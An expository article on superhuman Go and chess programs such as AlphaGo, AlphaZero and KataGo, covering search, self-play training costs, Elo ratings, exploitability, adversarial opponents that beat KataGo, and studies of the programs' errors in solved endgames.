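# Superhuman game-playing systems: their need for data, their exploitable weaknesses and the limits of repair by self-play

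## Perfect-information games, self-play and search

Superhuman game-playing systems are computer programs that play board games such as Go and chess better than any human. The best known is AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, which beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind followed it with AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. KataGo, an open-source program whose main developer is David Wu, is the strongest publicly available Go program, and many professionals study with it.

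These programs gain most of their strength by playing millions of games against themselves. Yet some have weaknesses that much weaker players can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

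### Games with nothing hidden

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games of perfect information. Zero-sum means that one player's win is the other's loss, so their results add up to zero. Perfect information means that both players see the whole state of the game at every move. Poker is an imperfect-information game because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) also counts games with simultaneous moves as imperfect-information games, because neither player knows the other's choice when choosing.

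In a finite game of this kind every position has a minimax value: the result of the position when both sides play perfectly from there. One finds it by working backwards. Score a finished game +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, always from the side of the player whose turn it is. For any earlier position s,

v(s) = max over legal moves of −v(next position).

The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved.

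A simple game illustrates the recursion. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces an empty pile has already lost, so v(0) = −1. With one or two stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins, so v(1) = v(2) = 1. With three left, both moves leave the opponent in a winning position, so v(3) = −1. With four left, taking one stone leaves the opponent with three, so v(4) = 1.

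In every game of this class, the recursion identifies a best move in each position, and a player who always makes that move secures at least the minimax value against any opponent. Optimal play therefore needs no randomness. Taking one stone from a pile of four, for example, is still the right move if the opponent knows in advance that it is coming. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who has guessed it, so the only safe strategy is to choose at random, giving each option equal probability. Poker players also have to mix their play, because someone who bets only on good cards reveals when their hand is strong. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) contrasts chess, which has an optimal deterministic strategy, with poker, where the optimal strategy is randomized.

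We can know that the value exists without knowing what it is. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly 10^123 possible sequences of moves for chess and 10^360 for Go. Checkers, with about 10^18 positions, is small enough that researchers have solved it, and Plaat gives its value as a draw. Nobody knows the value of the opening position for Go on the full board, and no computer will find it by running through the recursion.

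### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid, Black first. The stones do not move afterwards. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row normally end the game. The winner is whoever then holds more of the board, counting both stones and the empty points they surround. (Some rule sets count surrounded points and prisoners instead, with almost the same result.)

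Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group, which the American Go Association's *Rules of Go* calls a block. Diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they remove the whole group from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which is roughly like being in check in chess.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with one eye can still be captured. The opponent fills the outside liberties first and then plays into the eye, which is legal because the move captures the group. Two separate eyes make a group permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone in either one would have no liberties while the other stayed open. KataGo's rules page (2021) describes a more general notion, the pass-alive group, which the opponent could not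 capture even with any number of moves in a row. Much of the fighting in Go is over whether a surrounded group can make two eyes, or can capture some of the surrounding stones before its own liberties run out.

Single stones can sometimes capture and recapture each other on the same two points, in principle forever. The superko rule prevents this by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. A variant forbids the repetition only if the same player is to move, but John Tromp's *The game of Go* notes that the difference hardly ever matters. Superko also makes Go a finite game, since the number of positions is finite and none may recur. The state of the game then includes the list of past positions, but both players have seen those too, so Go still has perfect information.

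In Go, Black has an advantage from moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. The American rules set komi at 7.5, and Wang and colleagues used 6.5 in their experiments; the half point rules out ties. When the players are of unequal strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones on the board, which are in effect free moves. Two handicap stones are worth roughly 18 points between top players, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Wang and colleagues judge that a human professional with nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, practically every time.

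Go players usually stop once the outcome is clear and agree on which stones are dead. Tromp's rules let a computer score the game from the stones on the board, without such an agreement. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version of these rules, as KataGo's training often did. One of the attacks on KataGo depends on this scoring method.

### How a program chooses a move

Older chess programs combined a search with an evaluation formula written by hand. The search looked ahead as far as it could, and the formula scored the positions where the search stopped. Deep Blue used this approach to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, the approach never got beyond amateur level because there were too many moves to try and nobody could write a good enough formula.

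AlphaGo's designers replaced the handmade parts with neural networks, which are large adjustable functions that a computer fits to examples. The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, with higher probabilities for moves that look promising, so the search doesn't have to try all 250. The value network takes a position and outputs a number that predicts who will win, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. In KataGo, one network produces both the policy and value outputs.

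AlphaGo's policy network is a decent player by itself. Silver and colleagues had one version choose moves with no look-ahead, and it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) adds the look-ahead. It builds up a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one pass at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average value of the positions already examined beyond that move, and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search goes through the move.
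2. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and the networks evaluate it. AlphaGo also played a quick game from there to the end and mixed in the result.
3. The new evaluation goes into the averages of all the moves along the path.

Each such pass is called a visit. When AlphaGo has used up its visits for the turn, it plays the move the search visited most often. The number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program searches, and "no search" means the program plays straight from the policy network.

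The bonus determines which moves the search examines at all. In AlphaGo, it is proportional to a move's probability divided by one plus the move's number of visits. Suppose one move has a probability of 60% and another 5%, and they look equally good otherwise. After 11 visits, the first move's bonus falls to the level of the second's, and the search then tries the second. It would not try a move with a probability of 0.1% until the first had received 599 visits, so a search of a few hundred visits may never examine that move.

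Unlike the older minimax search, Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves out some moves. Plaat, who worked on game programs in the 1990s tradition, recalls that the point of minimax was to try every move, because a deep attack can hide behind a harmless-looking one. In theory, tree search omits moves only temporarily. Silver and colleagues note that as the number of visits grows without limit, the search converges on optimal play and its averages converge on the minimax value. In practice, the result depends heavily on which moves the policy network directs the search to and how accurately the value network evaluates the positions it reaches.

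Both networks get much or all of their training from self-play, meaning games between copies of the system. AlphaGo's policy network started from human games, while KataGo learns by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. Self-play affects what the value network's output means. Silver and colleagues would have liked to learn the value of each position under perfect play, but they could only train on the outcomes of games in which AlphaGo's own policy played both sides, so they used the value under that policy as an approximation. The approximation seems to be very good for positions that come up in ordinary strong play.

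### Elo ratings and the word "superhuman"

Go players, like chess players, compare strength by Elo rating. Each player has a number, and the gap D between two players gives the stronger one's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A 230-point rating advantage corresponds to winning 79% of the time. In May 2024, a player rated 3414 on Go Ratings, a website that rates professionals, lost to Shin Jin-seo, who was rated 3863. The formula gives Shin a 93% chance of winning. Four weeks later the same player, still rated 3414, beat Park Junghwan, who was rated 3669, a result expected about one time in five.

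Ratings come from results against a pool of opponents. A single number per player can summarise those results only if strength is roughly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. Ratings work well for people playing normal Go. A program counts as superhuman when its rating is above the best human's, so the term describes its results against ordinary opponents who are trying to play well, not against an opponent built to beat that particular program.

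Wang and colleagues estimated how the KataGo network they attacked, the strongest at the time of their main experiments, would rate against human players. They started from another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed from this that ELF would beat the best living player at least nine times in ten, which put its rating at 4245 or higher when the top human rating was 3845. They then used games between programs, and between KataGo networks at different numbers of visits, to relate the attacked network's rating to ELF's. By their estimate, the network rated about 2738 with no search, the level of a weak professional, and about 3063 with eight visits per move, inside the world's top 500. It was superhuman beyond 128 visits and reached about 4500 at 512.

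*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extended the chain to two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. At 64 visits, their ratings were 3951 and 3967, while the highest human rating on record was 3877.

These figures are rougher than they look. Wang and colleagues point out that 20 wins out of 20 show only that the true win rate is at least 83%, at 95% confidence, and the calculation also assumes that ratings are transitive at the top. But only a very large error would change the conclusion, because 64 or 128 visits is very little search. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo can evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If a variation there means a visit, 128 visits take about a tenth of a second.

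Handicap games give a more direct check. In July 2026 Shin, the world number one, won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that Shin had studied the program for months and had put the chance of winning at about 10%. The same article estimates that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones to compete with today's KataGo, and no professional now expects to beat a top program without a handicap. After the win, Shin still would not say that two stones were enough to beat KataGo consistently.

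## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learn, and how much play they need

AlphaGo learned from human games before it learned from its own. DeepMind trained it in three stages. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, dropped the human games and merged the stages into a single loop. KataGo uses the same loop, with changes that help it learn more from each game. All of these systems need a lot of play, partly because each game, however long, has only one result.

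### AlphaGo's three stages

AlphaGo's training began with supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce known answers. Silver and colleagues trained the policy network to predict the human's move in each of 29.4 million positions, taken from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server. After three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), it was right 57% of the time on positions it had not trained on. The best previous result was 44.4%. The team also trained a cruder policy, which was right only 24% of the time but picked a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo's search used this faster policy to play quick games to the end.

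Next came reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts to rewards instead of known answers. A copy of the policy network played games against earlier versions of itself. The result z was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For every move a that the network had played in a position s, training then shifted the network's parameters ρ in the direction

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ.

After a win, this makes every move the network played more probable, and after a loss, less probable. The rule is crude because winners also make bad moves and losers good ones, and these errors only average out over many games. The run took one day and 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games in all. The new network beat the one trained on human games more than 80% of the time. In training, it played against a growing pool of its older versions, because a network that only plays its current self can become too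 specialised in beating that one opponent.

The value network came last, and the first attempt failed. Silver and colleagues labelled each position in the human games with the winner of its game and trained the network to predict the label. But neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the 28 million training positions had only about 160,000 results between them. The network could memorise how each game ended without learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

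DeepMind fixed this by generating 30 million new games and taking only one training example from each. The supervised network played both sides up to a random point, the program then made one random legal move, and the stronger network from the reinforcement stage finished the game. The training example was the position right after the random move, together with the game's result. The error became 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the memorising had almost stopped.

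AlphaGo's search worked better with the supervised policy than with the reinforcement-trained one, even though the latter was the better player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move. If so, training that makes a policy play better can also make it less useful for guiding a search.

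### Starting from random play

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It has one network with a policy output and a value output. The network starts with random parameters, and its designers gave it the rules and the symmetries of the board but no Go strategy. For example, earlier programs had a built-in ban on filling one's own eyes, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn not to do this. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

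The team also trained the same kind of network on human games only. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a different order from people. One of the first tactics people learn is the ladder, a forced capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in training, after a good deal of subtler strategy. The original AlphaGo never had to learn them because its designers gave it the outcome of ladders as an input.

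AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in a preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), and then in a journal article, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). The algorithm is nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected each Go position to make eight training positions from it, but AlphaZero does not, because chess and shogi lack this symmetry. AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network in 400 games and used it for self-play only if it won more than 55% of them, whereas AlphaZero always plays with the latest network. In the 1,000-game chess match reported in the journal article, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, a champion program of the older kind.

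### The training loop

1. **Search.** In each position s, the program runs a search of fixed size: 1,600 visits in AlphaGo Zero, 800 in AlphaZero. At each step down the tree it follows the move a that maximises Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

   U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

   Q and U are the average value and the bonus described earlier, P is the policy's probability for the move, N counts visits, the sum runs over all moves b in the position, and c is a constant.
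2. **Choose a move.** The search turns its visit counts into probabilities,

   π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ),

   and the program draws its move from them. The number τ is the temperature.
3. **Finish the game.** The rules give the result z, which is 0 for a draw. For every position in the game, the program stores the position, the search probabilities π, and z from the viewpoint of the player to move.
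4. **Train.** For each stored position the network outputs move probabilities p and a value v. Training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the loss

   l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a) + k‖θ‖².
5. **Repeat.** The updated network plays the next games.

The square root in the search formula makes a neglected move's bonus grow as the search goes on. How soon the search tries the move depends on the value it assumes for an unvisited move. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, reports that AlphaZero treats such a move as a loss. If values run from −1 to 1, the position is even and c = 1, an unvisited move starts a full point behind the favourite. The search first tries it when the move's probability P times the square root of the total visits exceeds roughly 1. That takes about 400 visits for a move with a probability of 5%, and about 10,000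 for one at 1%, far more than AlphaZero's 800. KataGo assumes an unvisited move is only slightly worse than the current position, so its search spreads out sooner.

The first term of the loss pulls the value output towards the actual result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. The second term is smallest when the policy output equals the visit proportions. If the search gave two moves 75% and 25% of its visits and the network had given each 50%, the term is 0.69. A perfect match would reduce it to 0.56. The last term keeps the parameters small, which discourages memorising.

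Training works because a network with search plays much better than the same network without it. In Silver and colleagues' final tournament, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, and 5,185 with five seconds of search. The search's visit counts are therefore a better policy than the network's own output. Training moves that output towards the visit counts, so the next search starts from a better policy and produces better counts.

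### Where the randomness enters

Wu points out that, despite its name, Monte Carlo tree search in these programs is deterministic apart from computing effects and whatever randomness the programmers add. Without any randomness, two copies of one network would play the same game over and over, and the network would learn only from that game. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero add randomness in two main places.

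The first is noise at the root of the search tree, the position on the board. Before searching, the program replaces the policy's probabilities there with

P(s,a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a),

where the η(a) are random shares that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly it divides the total. AlphaZero uses α = 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, because the games differ in their number of legal moves. At 0.03 the division is very uneven. On an empty Go board, a typical draw gives more than half of the noise to about half a dozen of the 361 points. In each position, then, the program gives a few arbitrary moves a serious look and leaves most of the others about where they were. The replies that the search considers deeper in the tree get no noise at all.

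A look is sometimes too short to show that a move is good. Wu noticed in informal tests that the network may misjudge a good surprise move at first, and that its merit appears only several moves further on. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to each root move that the search tries at all:

minimum visits = √(2 · P · total visits).

For a move with a probability of 2% in a search of 800 visits, that makes about six visits. Most moves tried because of the noise are bad, so KataGo subtracts these extra visits before using the visit counts as a training target, unless the move turned out well enough that the search would have made them anyway.

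The other source of randomness is the temperature, τ. If three moves have received 1,200, 300 and 100 visits, at τ = 1 the program plays them with probabilities of 75%, 19% and 6%. As τ approaches 0, the probability of playing the first approaches 100%. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of a self-play game, which varied its openings. It then used a value near 0, so it played the most visited move and only the noise still added randomness. In evaluation games, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero always play the most visited move.

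### Games, time and hardware

TPUs in the table below are tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks. The third column counts every position used in a training update, including repeats.

| System | Self-play games | Positions in training | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, policy by self-play (2016) | 1.28 million | all moves of those games | 1 day | 50 GPUs |
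| AlphaGo, value network (2016) | 30 million | 1.6 billion, from 30 million different ones | 1 week | 50 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network (2017) | 4.9 million | 1.4 billion | 3 days | 64 GPUs for training |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network (2017) | 29 million | 6.3 billion | 40 days | 64 GPUs for training |
| AlphaZero, chess (preprint, 2017) | 44 million | 2.9 billion | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs for play, 64 for training |
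| AlphaZero, shogi (preprint, 2017) | 24 million | 2.9 billion | 12 hours | 5,000 TPUs for play, 64 for training |
| AlphaZero, Go (preprint, 2017) | 21 million | 2.9 billion | 34 hours | 5,000 TPUs for play, 64 for training |
| AlphaZero, Go (journal, 2018) | – | 2.9 billion | 13 days | 5,000 TPUs for play, 16 for training |

The two accounts of AlphaZero describe different Go runs, and the figure of 21 million games applies only to the earlier, 34-hour run. The later run took 13 days, a figure DeepMind (2018) also gives on its website. Both runs made 700,000 updates and used 5,000 TPUs to play games. The later run played for nine times as long, so it presumably produced many more games per update. That would fit with the number of updates each run needed to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which was 74,000 for the later run and 165,000 for the earlier one. The later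 run still took longer to reach that point, 30 hours rather than 8. The two accounts give the same training times for chess and shogi.

Most of the computing goes into playing games, because every move needs a search. At 150 moves per game and 1,600 visits per move, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games required more than a trillion network evaluations. The preprint's Go run took 0.2 seconds per move. At that rate, 21 million games of the same length take about 175,000 hours, or 35 hours when divided among 5,000 chips, which is almost exactly the training time in the table.

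AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after only four hours, but it had played about 19 million games by then. This estimate assumes that it played at a steady pace throughout its 700,000 updates, of which it had done 300,000.

Suppose a Go professional plays 50,000 games in a lifetime. This is a generous assumption, since it means playing more than three games a day for 40 years.

- AlphaGo Zero's three-day run of 4.9 million games equals 98 such lifetimes.
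- The preprint's 21 million Go games equal 420.
- The 40-day run of 29 million games equals 580.

To play 4.9 million games in 40 years, a person would have to finish 336 a day.

The comparison somewhat overstates how much more play the program needs than a professional. AlphaGo Zero passed the version that beat Lee Sedol halfway through its three days of training, after perhaps 2.5 million games, and the remaining games only extended its lead. Professionals also learn from teachers, books and the records of other people's games, while the program started from random moves. Silver and colleagues describe human Go knowledge as the product of millions of games over thousands of years. Even so, the program needed at least dozens of lifetimes of play to reach the level of the best humans. The supervised stage of AlphaGo used far fewer games, 160,000, or about three lifetimes on the same assumption,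 but it produced a policy much weaker than a top professional.

### Why it takes so many games

Game results carry very little information. A win or a loss is at most one bit, so the results of all 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would fit into about 600 kilobytes. Results are also noisy, because a player can be winning for 200 moves and then blunder, and the stored result labels all of the earlier positions as lost. Counting results would take about 10,000 games to distinguish a position that wins 51% of the time from one that wins 50%, if the difference must be twice the standard error. The network needs fewer games because it applies what it learns from one position to similar ones, but it still has to learn from wins and losses alone which features of a position mattered.

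The policy output gets much richer feedback than the value output because, as Wu explains, each move provides a full distribution of search visits as a policy target, while each game provides only one independent value example. Because of this scarcity, AlphaGo's value network needed a separate game for every position. AlphaGo Zero could train on whole games, partly because its single network must predict moves as well as results, which makes the results harder to memorise. Silver and colleagues compared one combined network with two separate ones on the same games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves, but its value error was lower and it played about 600 Elo points better.

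The targets also change during training. Early in the run, z comes from games between players who move almost at random. A position that such players usually win may be lost between good ones, so the label goes out of date as the network improves. The visit counts also go out of date, since they come from searches with an older network. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained only on its most recent 500,000 games, and by the end of the three-day run it had discarded about 90% of its games. Its openings show how quickly the data changed. After 10 hours, its most frequent corner sequence included a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often played a sequence that professionals also use, and it later switched to a new variation of its own.

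Discarding old games wastes data, but keeping them means training on poor play. KataGo therefore trains on a window of recent samples that grows more slowly than the total number of samples. By Wu's formula, when the total reaches 100 million, the window holds the latest 12 million.

Another reason is that every game starts from an empty board, so the program only practises a particular kind of middle-game fight if both copies of itself happen to play into one. If a type of position came up once in a million games, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would contain about five examples, and its window of 500,000 games would more often than not contain none. More games help, but if the network tends to play moves that avoid such positions, most of the additional play goes to situations it already handles well. Programmers can start some games from other positions instead, but this has its own drawbacks.

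The amount of training needed also depends on the size of the game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex is simple enough that trained programs can be compared with perfect play on small boards. The time AlphaZero's method took to come within 50 Elo points of perfect play, an expected score of 43% against a perfect player, grew roughly exponentially with the width of the board. On a 9×9 board it was still only about three hours on one consumer graphics card. The result suggests that near-perfect play in Go on a 19×19 board could take far more computation than superhuman play, although it would be rash to extend the curve itself to a different game with more than four times as many points.

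### What KataGo saved

Wu wanted to reach superhuman Go without DeepMind's hardware, so he designed much of the first version of KataGo to learn more from each game. Most importantly, he gave the network extra outputs that predict the final score difference and who owns each point on the board at the end of the game (Black, White or occasionally neither). One game then provides up to 361 ownership labels and a score, where AlphaZero would get only a win or a loss.

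Wu gives an intuition for why this helps, but admits to having no formal evidence for it. Suppose a program loses because it evaluated a group of stones as safe and the opponent captured it. The result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, so the network may need many similar games to learn this. Ownership labels show directly that it was wrong to predict that those stones would survive. In Wu's experiments, the extra outputs made learning much more efficient, and they still helped at strong amateur level.

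Other changes were smaller. KataGo also predicts the opponent's next reply, which Wu found helped very slightly. It trains on boards from 9×9 to 19×19 at once, which speeds up early learning because the program learns tactics faster on small boards and some of them carry over to larger ones. Wu's experiments suggest, however, that this makes the program somewhat weaker on the full board later. Training starts with a small, fast network and switches to larger ones once they predict better. Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo also receives some ready-made Go knowledge as input, such as which stones the opponent can capture by force, though it still learns to play entirely from its own games.

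KataGo trained for a week on about 30 GPUs and came close to the strength of a version of Leela Zero that Wu rated as likely professional and possibly just superhuman. Leela Zero was an open-source project that reproduced AlphaZero's method for Go with computing power from many contributors. Wu estimated that KataGo used about a fifth of the self-play computation that Leela Zero had needed to reach that level, but only between a thirtieth and a hundredth to reach moderate to strong amateur level. The advantage therefore shrank as the program got stronger, and Wu warned that some of the techniques might need to be changed or dropped in a longer run.

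KataGo has since been trained for much longer. By 2022, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on 56.6 million self-play games, more than any DeepMind run with a game count in the table. Assuming a person plays 50,000 games in a lifetime, that is over 1,100 lifetimes of play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the training took at least 15,881 days of computation on a single V100, a data-centre GPU. The week-long run on 30 GPUs in 2019 took 210 GPU-days, so the later network took about 75 times as much, ignoring differences between the chips. A small group with a few dozen GPUs could now train a program to professional strength at Go, but most of KataGo's computation came after it had reached that level.

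## Strong play, correct play and exploitability

A program that wins nearly all its games may still play many positions wrongly, and may lose every game to a particular opponent. Elo ratings measure only how well a player does against ordinary opponents. Correct play means never turning a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Safety means that no opponent can hold the player below the minimax value.

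A player that is correct in every position is safe, but a player can be safe without being correct everywhere, because its own moves may keep the game away from the positions it would misplay. Safety also does not guarantee good results against weak players. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so a player that picks at random among the drawing moves never loses, but it may fail to beat a beginner.

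### Best response and exploitability

Suppose a program always uses the strategy π. Write v(π, σ) for its average result against an opponent with strategy σ, where a win is +1 and a loss −1. The best response is the opponent strategy that makes this result as low as possible:

b(π) = argmin over σ of v(π, σ).

The program's exploitability is the gap between the minimax value of the starting position, v*, and its result against the best response:

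exploitability = v* − v(π, b(π)).

A small game shows how far this can be from the win rate. The opponent moves first and plays A or B. After A, the program wins whatever happens next. After B, the program can play C, which wins, or D, which loses. With correct play the program wins after either move, so v* = 1. But the program always answers B with D.

Ordinary opponents see that B loses to C, so they play A in 99% of games, and the program wins 99% of the time. The best response is to play B every time, which gives the program a result of −1. The program's exploitability is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2, the highest possible. If ordinary opponents played B only once in a million games, the program would win almost every game, but its exploitability would still be 2.

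A program that resigns on move one also has an exploitability of 2. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) makes the same comparison for chess, where a strong player with one losing line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. Randomness would lower the figure. If the program answered B with C nine times out of ten, its worst result would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its exploitability 0.2. But Go programs in match play are close to deterministic and half-point komi rules out draws, so a program playing a given colour is either unexploitable or completely exploitable. For this reason, the paper suggests also looking at how much training a new opponent needs before it starts to win.

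They average exploitability over the two sides, so we can show that a Go program is exploitable without knowing who wins Go. Under perfect play, one side gains what the other loses, so the two minimax values cancel and the average equals the average score of the two best responses. If some opponent always beats the program when it plays Black, and some opponent always beats it when it plays White, the average is 1, the maximum.

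### Estimating exploitability with a trained opponent

Nobody can compute the best response to a Go program exactly. Even if the program's moves are fixed and only the opponent's branch, 250 legal moves on each of the opponent's 75 turns give about 10^180 lines of play, and the program would have to run its search on each of its turns in every line. Timbers and colleagues say that the exact calculation is barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, and that Go has about 10^170.

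When exploitability can't be calculated exactly, researchers can estimate it by training an opponent to beat a frozen copy of the program. Because the program no longer changes, this is a learning problem with a single learner, and the usual methods apply. Timbers and colleagues used AlphaZero's kind of training, but the learner played against the frozen program instead of itself, and its search used the program's own policy network to predict the program's replies. The best response would score at least as well as the trained opponent, so the opponent's score gives a lower bound on exploitability. In Liar's Dice and a miniature form of poker, both small enough for an exact calculation, opponents with neural networks found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability.

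A lower bound on exploitability can be very loose. In their chess experiment, Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero and an opponent to exploit it. The opponent learned to beat an early version of the program, but not versions with at least twice as much training. The finished program could not beat Stockfish set above level 5, so much better players certainly existed. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won a game by chance and therefore had nothing to learn from. When training fails to find an exploit, we learn very little about whether one exists.

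Their Go program was stronger. Without any search, it won all its games against Pachi and GNU Go, two older programs. The trained opponent still learned to beat it reliably at every amount of search they tried, though the exploit took longer to find when the program searched more. The opponent waited until the board was almost full and then passed, and the program passed too. The program would have won by human conventions, but it lost because the computer's scoring counted dead stones that human players would have removed. Its value network predicted a win with complete confidence in the final position, so the error was real under the rules in use, but we learn little from it about fighting or territory.

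### Go endgames with a known answer

The best programs make mistakes even without an adversary. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, point out that both Black and White win games when a program plays itself. Between perfect players, every game would have the same result. To measure how often and where a program errs, researchers need positions whose true value they can calculate.

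Late Go endgames can provide them. When only a few separate areas of the board are unsettled, a solver can analyse each area separately and combine the answers using a mathematical theory of sums of games. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on 22 such problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. The study also used 22 equivalent problems with clearer boundaries, 126 positions from games the solver played against itself, and 371 simplified versions of one problem. A move was correct if it kept the best achievable result.

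| Positions | Number | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40% | 58% | 74% |
| Clearer versions | 22 | 36% | 62% | 77% |
| Solver's games | 126 | 78% | 94% | 98% |
| Simplified problem | 371 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two groups are much easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves. On the hard problems, KataGo chose a losing move about a quarter of the time, even with its strong network and some search.

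More search did not fix this. As Husna and Müller raised the limit in steps from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo switched between three losing moves, and by 25,600 visits nearly all of its search went into one of them. When Haque, Husna and colleagues extended this search to 200,000 visits, KataGo still put White's chances at 30–34% in a position that White wins by force. In another problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits and then abandoned it for a losing one, because it rated winning and losing moves about equally. Husna and Müller report that KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, and that it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

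They also played out 120 of the positions from the solver's games. Playing White, the solver won all 120, while KataGo won 109 (90.8%) and lost 11. (KataGo had 500 visits per move according to the paper, but 100 according to the slides.) The positions are composed problems with the smallest possible winning margin, so the results don't show how often KataGo would lose ordinary won games. Still, these problems contain no complicated fighting, and a person who knows the theory can solve them on paper.

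### Chess endgames and life-and-death problems

Chess has far better records of correct play. Researchers have worked backwards from checkmate through every position with up to seven pieces, kings included, and stored the results in databases called tablebases. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared tablebases with the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. The comparison covered every non-trivial position with three or four pieces in which a wrong move could change the game's result.

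In the four-piece endgames, about 20.6 million positions, the strong network made 47,581 mistakes without search, or 0.23%. With a search of 400 visits per move it made 714, about one in 29,000. A network with much less training made mistakes in 10% of the positions without search and 0.8% with it. In the three-piece endgames, the strong network with search made no mistakes. In the 400-visit failures that Haque, Wei and Müller examined closely, a longer search eventually corrected the mistake. In one position the program needed 12,000 visits to stop preferring a move that only draws.

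Adding a piece makes endgames harder for the program. Haque, Husna and colleagues tested it on a random 1% of the positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, and it had much more trouble holding draws than converting wins. Husna and Müller, summarizing this line of work, say that some five-piece endgames are far beyond even the strongest network with a deep search. They add that when researchers solved Awari, a traditional African board game, they found that its two best programs, which had seemed almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

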